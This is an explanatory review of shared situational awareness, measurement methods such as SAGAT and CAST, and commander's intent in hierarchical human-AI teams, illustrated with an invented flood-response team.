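# How a commander builds shared situational awareness in hierarchical teams of people and AI agents

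## What is shared situational awareness, and what is the commander's part in it?

A person has situational awareness when they notice what matters in a changing situation, understand what it means and foresee what comes next. Pilots need it, and so do fire officers at a flood. It is harder for teams than for individuals because no member sees everything and each member's actions affect the others. Shared situational awareness is the degree to which members correctly agree on what more than one of them needs to know.

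In a hierarchical team, authority is divided into levels, and each level reports to the one above. The commander has authority over the team's direction and final decisions. The term applies here in any field, not only the military. Subordinates work under the commander's direction and may be people, AI agents (programs that pursue a task with some independence), or people who direct their own AI agents.

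Most of the theory comes from the armed forces. Researchers have studied military teams in the field since the 1950s and 1960s, according to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022). Work on fighter aircraft in the late 1980s and early 1990s produced the main account of situational awareness. Psychologists who studied team training, notably for the US Navy, added an account of what teammates need to understand about each other. Research on human-AI teams has adopted both accounts, so its basic concepts rest largely on studies of people working with people.

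### From one person's awareness to a team's

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides situational awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a pilot who sees how several enemy fighters are arranged (level 1), recognises a known formation (level 2) and works out how aircraft in that formation are likely to attack (level 3). British emergency services use a similar sequence. JESIP's *Common operating picture* (2022), part of their joint doctrine, has responders ask what has happened, what it implies and what might happen next.

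Team situational awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that member's job requires. If a co-pilot knows something that the captain also needs to know but doesn't, the team's awareness is deficient. Shared situational awareness concerns only the overlap in what members' jobs require them to know.

The two-seat F-15E strike aircraft, which Endsley and Jones use as their case, shows the difference between shared and team awareness. The pilot flies and the weapons officer manages the weapons, but both need to know where the target is and when the weapons will be released. Shared awareness fails if the weapons officer doesn't know what the pilot knows about the target, and may then release the weapons at the wrong moment. It also fails if the weapons officer releases them without the pilot's knowledge, because the pilot may not be ready to turn away from the blast. If the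 weapons officer misreads a setting that only the weapons officer uses, team awareness fails because one member lacks information their job requires, even though shared awareness is intact because the two still agree on everything they both need to know.

A team with full team awareness also has shared awareness, because two people who are both right about a fact cannot disagree about it. But shared awareness does not guarantee full team awareness. Two members can agree and be right, agree and be wrong, disagree with one of them right, or disagree with both wrong. Endsley and Jones regard agreement on a wrong picture as the most dangerous state, because no disagreement arises to expose the error. In their example, an F-15E crew is confidently off course until an alarm warns of a mountain they did not expect. Their formal definition of shared awareness is based only on whether members have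 the same awareness, so the lost crew would rate highly. A commander needs a stricter definition that also requires the shared picture to be correct.

### A flood-response team

An invented team responding to a river flood in a town illustrates the overlap. A human commander directs two human section chiefs, one for rescue and one for supplies, and each chief directs two AI agents. In the rescue section, a search agent reads drone images and emergency calls to locate stranded people, and a boat agent assigns and routes the boats. In the supplies section, a stock agent tracks and forecasts the need for food, water and diesel, and a truck agent loads and routes the trucks.

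| What there is to know | Commander | Rescue chief | Search agent | Boat agent | Supplies chief | Stock agent | Truck agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and current priorities** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **Which roads and bridges are flooding, and when** | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | ● |
| **How many evacuees each shelter will receive** | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | |
| **Diesel left for boats, trucks and pumps** | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
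| Exact position of each stranded household | | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Quality of the drone images | | ● | ● | | | | |
| Stock in each warehouse | | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Load and driver hours of each truck | | | | | ● | | ● |

For shared awareness, the commander is mostly concerned with the rows in bold, which cross the boundary between the sections. The other rows matter just as much to the job, but a chief can look after them. Copying everything to everyone would do harm. Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail of each person's job creates noise that members must sort through to find what they need.

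Endsley and Jones also held that awareness exists only in a human mind, which leaves open what an AI agent could share. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, uses an operational definition, under which an agent "understands" something to the extent that it maintains a representation of it and acts compatibly with the team's situation. By this definition, the truck agent is aware that a bridge is flooding if its stored map shows the closure and its routes avoid the bridge. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (National Academies, 2022) says that both people and AI systems need an up-to-date model of the task and its surroundings, their teammates, and their own capabilities and limits.

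### Task models and team models

People use mental models to comprehend data and project what will happen next. A mental model is a simplified working understanding of a system, kept in long-term memory. For example, a reading on a river gauge means little to someone who does not know how the river behaves. Situational awareness is momentary by comparison. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) explains that it arises when someone applies a mental model to the current situation.

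Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who introduced the idea of shared mental models, proposed in 1993 that each team member holds up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and the way the team interacts. Later researchers usually combine these into two. A task model is a member's understanding of the task, its procedures and its likely outcomes. A team model is a member's understanding of the teammates' roles, abilities, habits and typical errors. For example, the supplies chief's task model includes how fast a shelter uses water, and the chief's team model includes the fact that the truck agent plans badly when road reports are an hour old.

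Narayanan and Feigh point out in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* that team models are the less stable of the two because they depend on who is in the team. If a new boat agent joins, the rescue chief's team model is immediately out of date, even though the river hasn't changed.

Team members with similar mental models tend to draw the same conclusions from the same data without having to discuss them. Endsley and Jones cite a 1991 study in which the better aircrews communicated less often than the worse ones, and they think shared mental models are the most likely explanation. The 2022 review summarises firmer evidence from a 2006 field study of 71 military combat teams, in which the similarity of members' models of the task and of teamwork each predicted performance. All of these teams consisted of people.

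Endsley and Jones argue that team members with different jobs neither need identical mental models nor are likely to have them. They largely accept the psychologist Duffy's 1993 objection that if everyone thinks alike, there is little reason to have several people. Members need enough in common to understand and foresee the actions that affect each other's work. The rescue chief doesn't need to know about warehouse stock, but has to know that eighty evacuees arriving at one shelter will empty its water tank by evening.

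### Why one display does not produce one interpretation

The usual technical solution is a common operational picture, a single display of the relevant information that every part of the team can see. Baber and McMaster, in *Common Operating Pictures*, compare it to a blackboard architecture in artificial intelligence, where all members post to one store and read from it on equal terms. For the flood team, it would be a live map of water levels, boats, trucks and shelters.

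Such displays probably help. The 2022 review cites work that links shared displays with better team performance, but it also notes that one of the main studies treated a shared display as proof of a shared task model and never measured the models. This overlooks errors in interpretation. A display provides level 1, but levels 2 and 3 depend on the viewer's mental model, so viewers with different models will assess the same data differently. On the flood map, a road under a metre of water is closed to the truck agent but is a new route for the boat agent. Both are right, and the chiefs misunderstand each other only when one reports the road as "open" and the other takes the word in the wrong sense. In a real example from Endsley and Jones, the US Navy and the US Air Force attach different meanings to the word "engage".

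Lindley and colleagues found the same gap in office work with AI agents. They followed a four-person group within a scientific team that kept its notes, specifications and data definitions in one repository, open to both people and agents. Members did not always check it for updates, it did not highlight changes, and agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant. The team also used an agent to put structured questions to its members one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to the same question. In a second team, of machine-learning researchers, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but had subtly different ideas of priorities and success. Agents made this worse by raising the volume of output beyond what any one person understood. These cases show that people can have full access to the same information and still disagree without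 noticing. They are small and qualitative, and a third concerns the researchers' own group, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

AI agents can also disagree about the same data. In an experiment by Narayanan and Feigh, a person placing relief supplies in a storm-struck city received advice from two agents, each of which condensed the same flooding and no-go data into a summary map. In one condition, the experimenters made the agents process the data in incompatible ways, so the person received two conflicting maps. Narayanan and Feigh call this dissonance. A common display would have shown both maps accurately without resolving the conflict between them.

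Better displays are part of the remedy. The National Academies recommends displays that fit each role but also let each member see what the same information means for another role. For example, the truck agent's map could show, on request, which closed roads the boats are using. Someone still has to notice when two members have drawn different conclusions and decide between them.

### What the commander does

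The commander's work for awareness comes to five things: framing the problem, stating the purpose, gathering reports, resolving conflicts and reassigning work.

Framing the problem comes first because members who disagree about it will read every later report differently. In the studies that Endsley and Jones review, effective crews agree on what the problem is before they look for solutions. But a team can trust that shared understanding too much. In a 1996 training exercise by Taylor, Endsley and Henderson, teams had to find a set of items, stage a mock bombing raid and reach a pick-up point on time. Some teams first watched a video that walked them through the mission. They did very well while events matched the video, but were far more likely than the others to fall into the traps where events differed from it. The better teams checked at each step whether everyone still had the same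 picture. The flood commander can do this by stating the assumptions the plan depends on, such as when the bridge will close, and asking about them again.

When a commander states the purpose, members can judge new facts without waiting for orders. Soldiers do this with a short statement called commander's intent. Captains of effective aircrews stated more of their plans and intentions aloud than other captains did, explained more, and gave more warnings of what might come. These observations are of crews that were already good, so they do not prove that a poor captain would get the same result by copying these habits.

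The same captains ran what Endsley and Jones call a democratic environment, which matters for gathering reports because rank distorts what a team hears. A 1953 study of bomber crews found that the pilot's views carried more weight than other members' even when the pilot was wrong, and that crews tended to neglect the gunner and the navigator even when those two were right. A commander who wants information from the search agent or the junior officer has to deliberately correct for the effect of rank.

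A flood in Gloucestershire, England, shows why the last two tasks need someone with authority. In July 2007 rising water threatened the Walham electricity substation, which supplied more than 500,000 homes. For *Multi-agency operations*, McMaster and Baber (2012) interviewed six of the people who planned and ran its defence. They write that each agency holds "pieces of the puzzle" at the start of an emergency. Refuelling had become so pressing across the county that the fire service reassigned the work of coordinating it to a new command post created solely for that purpose. But when the incident commander at Walham asked that post for diesel, he or she was told that other incidents took priority and was given no estimate of when fuel would come. Without diesel the pump generators could stop, the substation could flood, and the county might have to evacuate. The incident commander had to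 ask the deputy chief fire officer to intervene, and only that officer's authority ensured that the fuel would arrive in time.

The request had reached the right post, but the sender and receiver disagreed about its priority. The sender judged it from the water's edge, while the receiver had to weigh it against other requests, and neither could overrule the other. In the flood team, the same dispute would arise between the rescue chief, who wants diesel for boats, and the supplies chief, who wants it for trucks. The commander can settle it only with some grasp of both positions, and then has to tell both chiefs the reason for the decision, or they will rank the next request by their old priorities.

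### Hierarchies compared with teams of peers

A hierarchy is one way to organise people and AI agents. Another is a team of peers, whose members have equal rank and work on common goals with common information. *Influence of Human-AI Team Structuring on Shared Mental Models*, a Georgia Institute of Technology poster by Narayanan and Feigh, compares the capabilities and challenges of the two structures. Their comparison, rearranged by topic, follows.

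| | Peer team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | Faster | Slower |
| Information overload | A risk | Less of a risk |
| Individual workload | May be greater | Lower |
| Communication | Less necessary | Efficiency depends on its being timely and effective |
| Awareness | Mutual awareness is easier to establish | Members have partial awareness and may lack context; those at the top struggle to follow each member |
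| Finding the source of a fault | Easier | Difficult |
| Division of the task | Hard to break down; the human makes both strategic and operational decisions | Tasks divide among members according to their strengths; strategic and operational work are separate |

The poster presents these as considerations, not measurements, and some will depend on the task. Together they describe a trade-off in which a hierarchy protects its members from overload by giving each of them part of the picture, but this makes shared awareness difficult. The flood commander does not have to review the drone images, but depends on the rescue chief and the search agent to pass up any image that would change the plan.

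The delay can be serious. Before the Gulf War of 1991, according to Endsley and Jones, the US-led air forces typically took weeks to gather intelligence and turn it into a central tasking order. During the war they cut the cycle to 72 hours, but the intelligence behind a plan had still aged by the time crews received the plan. Endsley and Jones wanted teams to share information directly while the command centre kept strategic oversight. In the flood team, the boat agent can likewise tell the truck agent about a flooded bridge at once, and inform the two chiefs and the commander at the same time.

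Some direct contact among subordinates may be necessary for the group to count as a team. The National Academies' definition of a team excludes people who each report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders, because their work is not interdependent. The National Academies also notes that researchers generally agree, on both ethical and practical grounds, that a human should be in charge of a human-AI team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI systems teammates because the word may mislead users about what the systems can do. The National Academies committee replies that a teammate need not be an equal in authority or responsibility, and a hierarchy makes that inequality explicit.

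Experiments have not caught up with the hierarchies used in practice. Narayanan and Feigh observe that studies of shared mental models have largely treated people and AI agents as peers. Their own experiment with the conflicting maps put one person above two agents, so it had one level fewer than the flood team.

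## How can anyone tell whether awareness is shared?

People can wrongly believe they share an understanding of the situation, as the machine-learning researchers in the Microsoft study did, so asking a team whether everyone understands is a poor test. To measure shared awareness, researchers instead question members about the situation and compare their answers, or infer what members knew from how the team acts.

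### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-known way of questioning members is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. It has five steps:

1. Researchers list what each job requires its holder to know and write questions from the list. Some questions ask for facts, others for what the facts mean or what will happen next.
2. They run the simulation, stop it at a moment the members cannot predict, and hide the displays.
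3. Each member answers alone and from memory.
4. The researchers mark the answers against the simulator's own record of that moment.
5. They restart the simulation and repeat the procedure at later stops.

*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes a version of the technique for air traffic controllers. Each time the simulation stops, the controller first marks the position of each aircraft on a map of the sector. The simulator's record cannot be used to score answers about the future, so an experienced observer judges what someone with perfect knowledge would have foreseen.

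In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) used two studies to test whether the interruptions change how people work, and found that they did not disturb normal behaviour.

In *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Kim (2021) used SAGAT with 22 three-person teams. Two members of each team drove robotic vehicles around a simulated battlefield and looked for targets. The third was a coordinator, a role close to a commander's, who had a full map but could not see the battlefield. The coordinator had to follow the operators' progress and call in artillery or repairs. Kim stopped each of two missions once and asked all three members, without letting them confer, about the team's status and one another's progress, among other things. Kim then averaged their three scores.

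An average of this kind measures how much the members know, but not whether they know the same things. If two members each get half the questions right, they may know the same half or opposite halves. To measure shared awareness, researchers have to compare the members' answers with each other, question by question.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the flood commander and the rescue chief answer ten questions about things they both need to know, such as when the bridge will close and how much diesel is left.

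| Result | Questions | Agreement | Accurate shared awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One is right and the other wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are wrong in different ways | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **6** |

Suppose two team members each answer the same ten questions about the situation. They agree on seven, but only six of those shared answers are right, so their accurate shared awareness is six out of ten. Their average individual score is seven, since they give 14 right answers out of 20. Neither the average nor the agreement score shows that they share a wrong answer to one question.

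That question may matter most, because only a check against an outside source, such as the river gauge, will expose a mistake that both of them share. If only one of them is right, a conversation could be enough, provided that one speaks up and the other listens. If they are wrong in different ways, they will learn from a conversation that something is wrong, but not what the right answer is.

In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) developed a way to score the awareness shared by two team members and correct that score for accuracy. They tested it in a military rescue exercise and concluded that ignoring errors in the scoring may lead researchers to overestimate how well a team will perform.

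Correcting for errors is harder outside a simulator, where there may be no record of the truth. For two field experiments with emergency management teams in the oil and gas industry, *The 'similarity index' as a measure of situation awareness in field studies* (2013) proposes comparing each member's answers with the team's average answer. This is practical, but a team that agreed on wrong answers would still score well.

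The form of the questions also affects how often guessing looks like shared awareness. Two people who guess at a yes-or-no question will agree half the time and both be right a quarter of the time. With four equally likely options, those figures fall to a quarter and a sixteenth. Chance agreement is even less likely in a task such as marking positions on a map.

In the rescue exercise, Saner and colleagues also found that shared awareness was better the further people were from the central joint-service team, the organisational hub. One possible reason is that people further from the hub deal with fewer subjects and colleagues. The finding is a correlation from a single exercise, but it gives a commander at the hub reason to doubt that a central position brings shared awareness.

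A single stop also shows little about when team members learned what they know. According to *From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"*, a concept paper on how awareness develops in teams, most methods measure how accurate and how similar members' knowledge is, but neglect when each member acquires it. If the rescue chief learns at 3:00 that the bridge is closing and the commander learns at 3:25, a stop at 3:30 will show that they agree, even though the commander may have sent trucks towards the bridge before 3:25.

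Nobody can pause a real flood to ask people questions, so one alternative is to ask them while they work. Jones and Endsley (2004), in *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, tested this and found that the accuracy and speed of the answers were only weakly related to SAGAT scores. The answers were also related to workload, so a slow reply may mean that the person is busy rather than unaware. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier still, but such ratings tend to reflect confidence. Salmon and colleagues (2006), in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed the existing techniques and concluded that no valid and reliable one had yet emerged for command-and-control settings.

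### Judging awareness from what a team does

Some researchers doubt that individual answers are the right thing to measure. The psychologist Nancy Cooke and colleagues hold that a team's thinking takes place in its communication and coordination, a theory called interactive team cognition. If so, a team whose members do badly on individual questions may still be well aware as a team, if the right information reaches the right person at the right time. Researchers who accept this theory study the exchanges between members, particularly when something unexpected happens.

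In 2006, Gorman, Cooke and Winner turned this into a method called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). As Kim describes it, the experimenters stage a surprise that no member can deal with alone. In one of Kim's experiments, a robotic vehicle lost its vision while evacuating a civilian, and the other vehicle had to lead it to the extraction site. An observer records who noticed the problem first, who discussed it, who acted on it and whether the team overcame it. The observer compares this record with an ideal response, the least communication that would have solved the problem. This comparison gives a hit rate, which is the share of the necessary communication that took place, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of the unnecessary communication that took place.

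In an exercise with the flood team, the organisers might tell only the truck agent that a bridge has closed. The commander, both chiefs and the boat agent also need to know, but the search agent and the stock agent do not. If the news reaches three of the four who need it and one of the two who don't, the hit rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 50%.

Kim used both methods on the same teams. Each team faced 13 roadblocks, including nine routine artillery calls and four unexpected events. Teams with higher SAGAT scores tended to overcome more of them (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The CAST hit rate had almost no relation to the share of roadblocks overcome (-0.07) and no significant relation to the SAGAT scores (-0.22).

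Kim still regards CAST as closer to team efficiency because it captures more than the sum of individual awareness, although these correlations suggest the opposite. They do not refute the theory, since there were only 22 teams and average hit rates were mostly above 85%, which left little room for good and bad teams to differ. But a commander should not assume that a team that talks to the right people will solve the problem.

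Kim also compared the targets on the coordinator's map with their real positions. The coordinator could learn about targets only from the operators' reports and feedback from outside support, so the map shows how much of what the operators saw reached the coordinator, and how accurately. Average accuracy ranged from 69% to 85% across phases of differing difficulty and teams with more or less detailed instructions, but neither factor made a statistically significant difference. A flood commander could run the same check after an exercise by comparing the command map with the boats' and trucks' position logs.

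A simpler measure, the anticipation ratio, requires only a record of messages. It is the amount of information that members send divided by the amount that others request. If the rescue chief sends the commander twelve pieces of information in an hour and the commander asks for four, the ratio is 3. A ratio above one suggests that members foresee what others will need, which requires some understanding of one another's jobs. Better-performing human teams tend to have higher ratios.

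The ratio is less informative about AI agents. A search agent that forwards every drone image will have a very high ratio but hide the one image that matters among the rest. The ratio also rises when a commander stops asking questions, either because the reports are good or because the commander doesn't realise anything is missing. It therefore needs a second measure alongside it, such as the share of messages the receiver used.

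### Compatible pictures instead of identical ones

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues depart further from Endsley's account in their theory of distributed situational awareness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, explain that the theory treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Members have different views of the situation because they have different jobs, and these views need to be compatible but not identical. Members pass one another the parts of their views that the receiver can interpret and use, in what the theory calls a transactive exchange.

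Suppose a flooded road is open to boats but closed to trucks. If researchers ask the boat agent and the truck agent whether the road is usable, a simple comparison counts their answers as a disagreement, but on the distributed account they are compatible. A researcher who follows Stanton and Salmon would trace where each important fact entered the system, who passed it on, and whether it reached the member who needed it in time and in a usable form.

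The theories differ less than they first appear to, because Endsley and Jones also reject the idea that everyone should know everything. They would ask both agents how deep the water is, since both should agree on that, and leave each to work out what the depth means for its own vehicles. But someone has to decide in advance which facts the agents must share, and that list changes in a fast-moving emergency. Tracing information doesn't require a fixed list, but it can miss errors, because two members can have compatible views and both be wrong about the bridge. A commander therefore has reason to use both methods, asking questions about the few facts that must be the same for everyone and tracing information for the rest.

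Gao and colleagues favour the distributed view for human-AI teams partly because it can include members that are neither people nor simple tools. They object that researchers still measure situational awareness only in humans and treat machines as part of the surroundings, although AI systems need their own awareness to coordinate with people.

### What it means to question an AI agent

To find out whether the truck agent is aware, in the operational sense, that the bridge has closed, someone can ask the agent, inspect its stored map, or check whether its routes avoid the bridge.

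A SAGAT question should show what an agent was working from before the question came, but the answer may only show what the agent can find out when asked. Suppose the agent runs on a language model and can look up road reports. The question may prompt it to fetch the latest report and answer correctly, while three trucks are still following a route that crosses the bridge.

For a person, hiding the displays deals with this problem. The nearest equivalent for software would be to copy the agent's state at the moment of the stop, cut the copy off from outside data and question the copy. The original could keep working, whereas a human member has to stop work to answer. This is a possible design but not an established method. The copy's answers would still need checking against the stored map and the routes, because an agent can give a plausible answer that played no part in its decisions.

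Some agents cannot answer questions, so their behaviour is the only practical evidence of whether they share awareness. An experiment with simulated emergency services shows how much relying on behaviour limits the conclusions.

### An experiment with human, mixed and AI-only teams

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of three-member team in NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in a fictional city. One member controlled police units, one fire units and one hazardous-materials units. They had to send the right units to each incident, often in a particular order, before time ran out. For example, a collision involving a tanker required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck.

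Ten teams had three people, ten had two people and one AI agent, ten had one person and two AI agents, and ten had three AI agents. Each team played five rounds of about five minutes each. The agents had learned the game through 200,000 iterations of reinforcement learning, in which software improves through rewards over many attempts. People could send one another messages, but the agents could neither send nor read them.

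McNeese and colleagues inferred team situational awareness from behaviour. A team earned up to three points for sending the right units in the right order and up to two for having them arrive close together. After the last round, the human members also completed a survey on perceived team cognition, which is how far they felt team members shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted well.

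| Team | Task performance | Team situational awareness | Perceived team cognition (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Lowest | Lowest | 74.8 |
| Two people, one AI agent | Middle | High | 43.8 |
| One person, two AI agents | Middle | High | 43.0 |
| Three AI agents | Highest | High | No survey |

The two kinds of mixed team performed about equally well, roughly 17% below the AI-only teams and about twice as well as the human-only teams. Situational awareness did not differ significantly between the mixed and AI-only teams. People in the human-only teams, which performed worst, felt that they understood their teammates better than people in the mixed teams did.

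In McNeese and colleagues' statistical model, higher ratings of perceived team cognition went with lower scores, although the paper concludes that these ratings did not predict performance. Most of this probably reflects who was in the team, since human-only teams gave high ratings and played badly, while teams with an expert agent gave low ratings and played well. The model did not separate the kinds of team, so it cannot show whether mixed teams that felt a stronger common understanding did better or worse than other mixed teams. But it does show that a commander comparing teams of different composition can't rely on how well people feel they understand one another.

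The awareness scores also call for caution, because sending the right units quickly raised both awareness and performance scores, so the two were bound to rise together. The agents' training rewarded them for moving units towards suitable incidents. Their high awareness scores show that they coordinated well, but not whether they represented their teammates' intentions or could have foreseen a new kind of emergency.

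The members also had little to share, because the agents received the full state of the game at every turn and the human players could see all the incidents and a map. The three roles carried equal responsibility, and nobody was in charge. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a commander who depends on subordinates for information.

### How few experiments have a hierarchy

That limitation is common. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers by team make-up, each member's work, and how leadership and communication worked.

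| Feature | How many |
|---|---|
| One human with one AI | 34 of 53 papers |
| A designated leader | 29 of 54 experiments |
| Communication through a central member, or hub | 3 of 54 experiments |
| Humans managing others | 20 of 54 experiments |
| AIs managing others | 2 of 54 experiments |
| Several humans with several AIs | None |

The 29 experiments with a designated leader provide less support for claims about hierarchies than their number suggests, because 27 of them had only one person and one AI. In the most common arrangement, used in 18 experiments, an AI recommends an answer, such as the label for an image, and a person makes the final decision. The person has authority, but there is no second subordinate whose understanding of the situation might conflict with the first's, and no intermediate level where a report could be lost or distorted.

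Only two experiments combined a designated leader with more than one subordinate. In one, a person and two AI agents filled supermarket orders. In the other, a person used demonstrations and corrections to teach five drones how to move. Team members in both experiments communicated through a hub. The third experiment with a hub was a word-guessing game whose members shared leadership.

Hughes and Habli's review included only papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, and its search covered work up to April 2025. This leaves out papers that use only the terms "human-agent" or "human-autonomy" (Kim's term) for these teams. One of the two researchers did all the classification, and some of the categories had to be reinterpreted because psychologists had devised them for human teams. A wider search would probably find more hierarchies, but it would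 have to find a great many to change the overall result.

Hughes and Habli warn against applying findings from one kind of team to another, even when both are called human-AI teams. A result about a person who accepts or rejects a recommendation may not hold for a chief who must reconcile the outputs of two agents and then report to a commander. None of the 54 experiments tested a team like the flood team, which has three people and four AI agents on three levels. Claims about such hierarchies therefore have to draw on studies of people commanding people, or on experiments that reproduce one part of the chain at a time.

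## How does a commander make the purpose and the plan understood?

A plan covers the situation its author expected. When something else happens, subordinates who know only their own tasks must stop and ask for new orders or carry on with tasks that no longer help. Armies try to prevent both with commander's intent, a short statement of purpose, method and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders.

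### Commander's intent and mission command

Commanders stated their intent before the practice had a name. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, none of them could go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. A captain who lost sight of the flagship in the smoke therefore still knew what Nelson wanted. IDA, a US defence research institute, cites Nelson's instruction as an example of clearly stated intent.

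Mission command is the style of command that relies on such statements. The commander decides what the team must achieve and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it, and most Western armed forces say they practise it, although they apply it quite differently. The commander still has to assign roles, set rules and watch how the situation develops. When the plan fails, subordinates have a duty to act on their own judgement, but only within the commander's intent. The doctrine calls this disciplined initiative.

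*Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) explains why it should help for subordinates to know the purpose of the plan. The commander sees the whole operation, but only through reports, while each subordinate sees a small part of it directly. When something unexpected happens, the commander depends most on reports, but subordinates have the least time to send them. Subordinates who already know the purpose can deal with the surprise first and report afterwards.

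Surprises are common. In a 1987 field study that Shattuck and Woods cite, an expert system, an early kind of AI program, guided technicians through a task, and the correct solution departed from the predetermined plan in 78% of cases. Research in nuclear power plants found that in such situations some operators erred by continuing to follow a procedure that events had made useless, and others by improvising without the knowledge or guidance they needed to reach the goal.

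Deciding how much freedom to allow is harder. A detailed plan keeps subordinates coordinated but stops them from adapting, while a loose plan lets them adapt in ways that may conflict. If both flood chiefs respond sensibly to a closed bridge without consulting each other, the boats may take people to one shelter while the trucks take water to another.

### An intent statement for the flood team

Suppose the plan is for boats to bring evacuees to a school on the north bank, and for trucks to carry water there across the bridge. The commander issues this statement with the plan:

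| Part | What the commander writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get everyone in the flooded streets to safety, and keep them safe until the river falls. |
| Method | Boats clear the lowest streets first. Trucks stock each shelter before evacuees reach it. |
| End state | By 10:00 tonight nobody remains in a flooded house, and every shelter in use has food and water for 24 hours. |
| Priorities | The pumps keep their reserve of diesel. Boats have first call on the rest. |
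| Limits | No truck enters moving water. Tell me at once if we are likely to miss the end state by more than 30 minutes. |
| If you cannot reach me | Act on the purpose within the limits, agree any change with the other section, and report when you can. |

The first three rows are the intent itself. The others are rules that make it easier to apply.

At 3:00 the bridge closes. The supplies chief has four trucks of water on the way to the school and cannot reach the commander. A detour would get the trucks there at 6:00, but the first evacuees will arrive at 4:30. If the order had been only "take water to the school", the chief would have had to take the detour. Under the statement, water should arrive before people do, but the shelter doesn't have to be the school. The chief finds a sports hall on the south bank that the trucks can reach by 4:00, and asks the rescue chief to land evacuees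 there instead. Once the rescue chief agrees, both sections switch to the hall without a new order.

The truck agent can use the same statement, but with less authority. If its only goal is to reach the school as soon as possible, it will meet that goal by finding the best detour and forecasting arrival at 6:00. If it also has the intent, it can compare that time with the boat agent's forecast for the evacuees and recognise that the plan has failed. It should not choose a new shelter itself, because that choice also commits the rescue section. It can send the supplies chief both options and hold the trucks at the last junction from which they can still reach either place.

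For this to work, the agent needs access to the boat agent's forecast as well as the statement. An agent built on a language model may understand "before evacuees reach it" but have no way to find out when they will arrive.

### How often subordinates match the commander's intent

Shattuck and Woods worked with four US Army battalions to test how well subordinates follow a commander's intent when something unexpected happens. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare a counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

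The researchers read these orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy situation kept a company from carrying out its assigned task, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion's intent statement contained enough information to decide how to respond to both. The battalion commander said what he or she expected each company commander to do. The company commanders, who did not know that the study was about intent, thought aloud on video as they decided, and the battalion commander then judged their responses.

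With 16 company commanders and two surprises each, there were 32 decisions:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The company commander matched the intent | 11 (34%) |
| The answers matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| The battalion commander accepted an answer that was substantially different | 3 |
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

The battalion commanders themselves counted 17 matches, or 53%. They accepted the three different answers because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines". A commander who checks only whether subordinates seem to be doing roughly the right thing will therefore overestimate how well they have understood.

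Company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match the intent generally did not mention the statement. Some waited for more information, and some kept to their assigned task even though an event nearby threatened the whole battalion. Shattuck adds in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of terms such as "delay". The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, but there was no clear link between time served together and how well they did.

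These results show that issuing a clear intent statement is not enough. They do not show that intent statements are useless, since every battalion had one and there was no comparison group without. They also do not show that the company commanders chose badly, because their decisions were judged against what the battalion commander expected, not against the outcome of a battle. Shattuck points out an inherent difficulty: subordinates interpret the intent before the operation but need it only once events no longer match the picture the commander based it on. Army schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in using other people's.

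The company commanders had all briefed their plans back, but two-thirds of their decisions still missed the intent. This kind of briefing checks whether a subordinate understands the plan. To find out what the subordinate will do when the plan fails, the commander has to ask about a failure. The flood commander could ask each chief, "The bridge closes at 3:00 and you can't reach me. What do you do?" The four battalion commanders said seeing such answers gave them a clear picture of how well they had communicated.

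### Briefings before the task and updates during it

*Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) gives more encouraging evidence about briefings. The researchers put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person teams, each of which operated a tank platoon in a simple simulation. They varied the leader's briefing, whether the team was trained in how to interact, and whether the situation was routine or new to the team.

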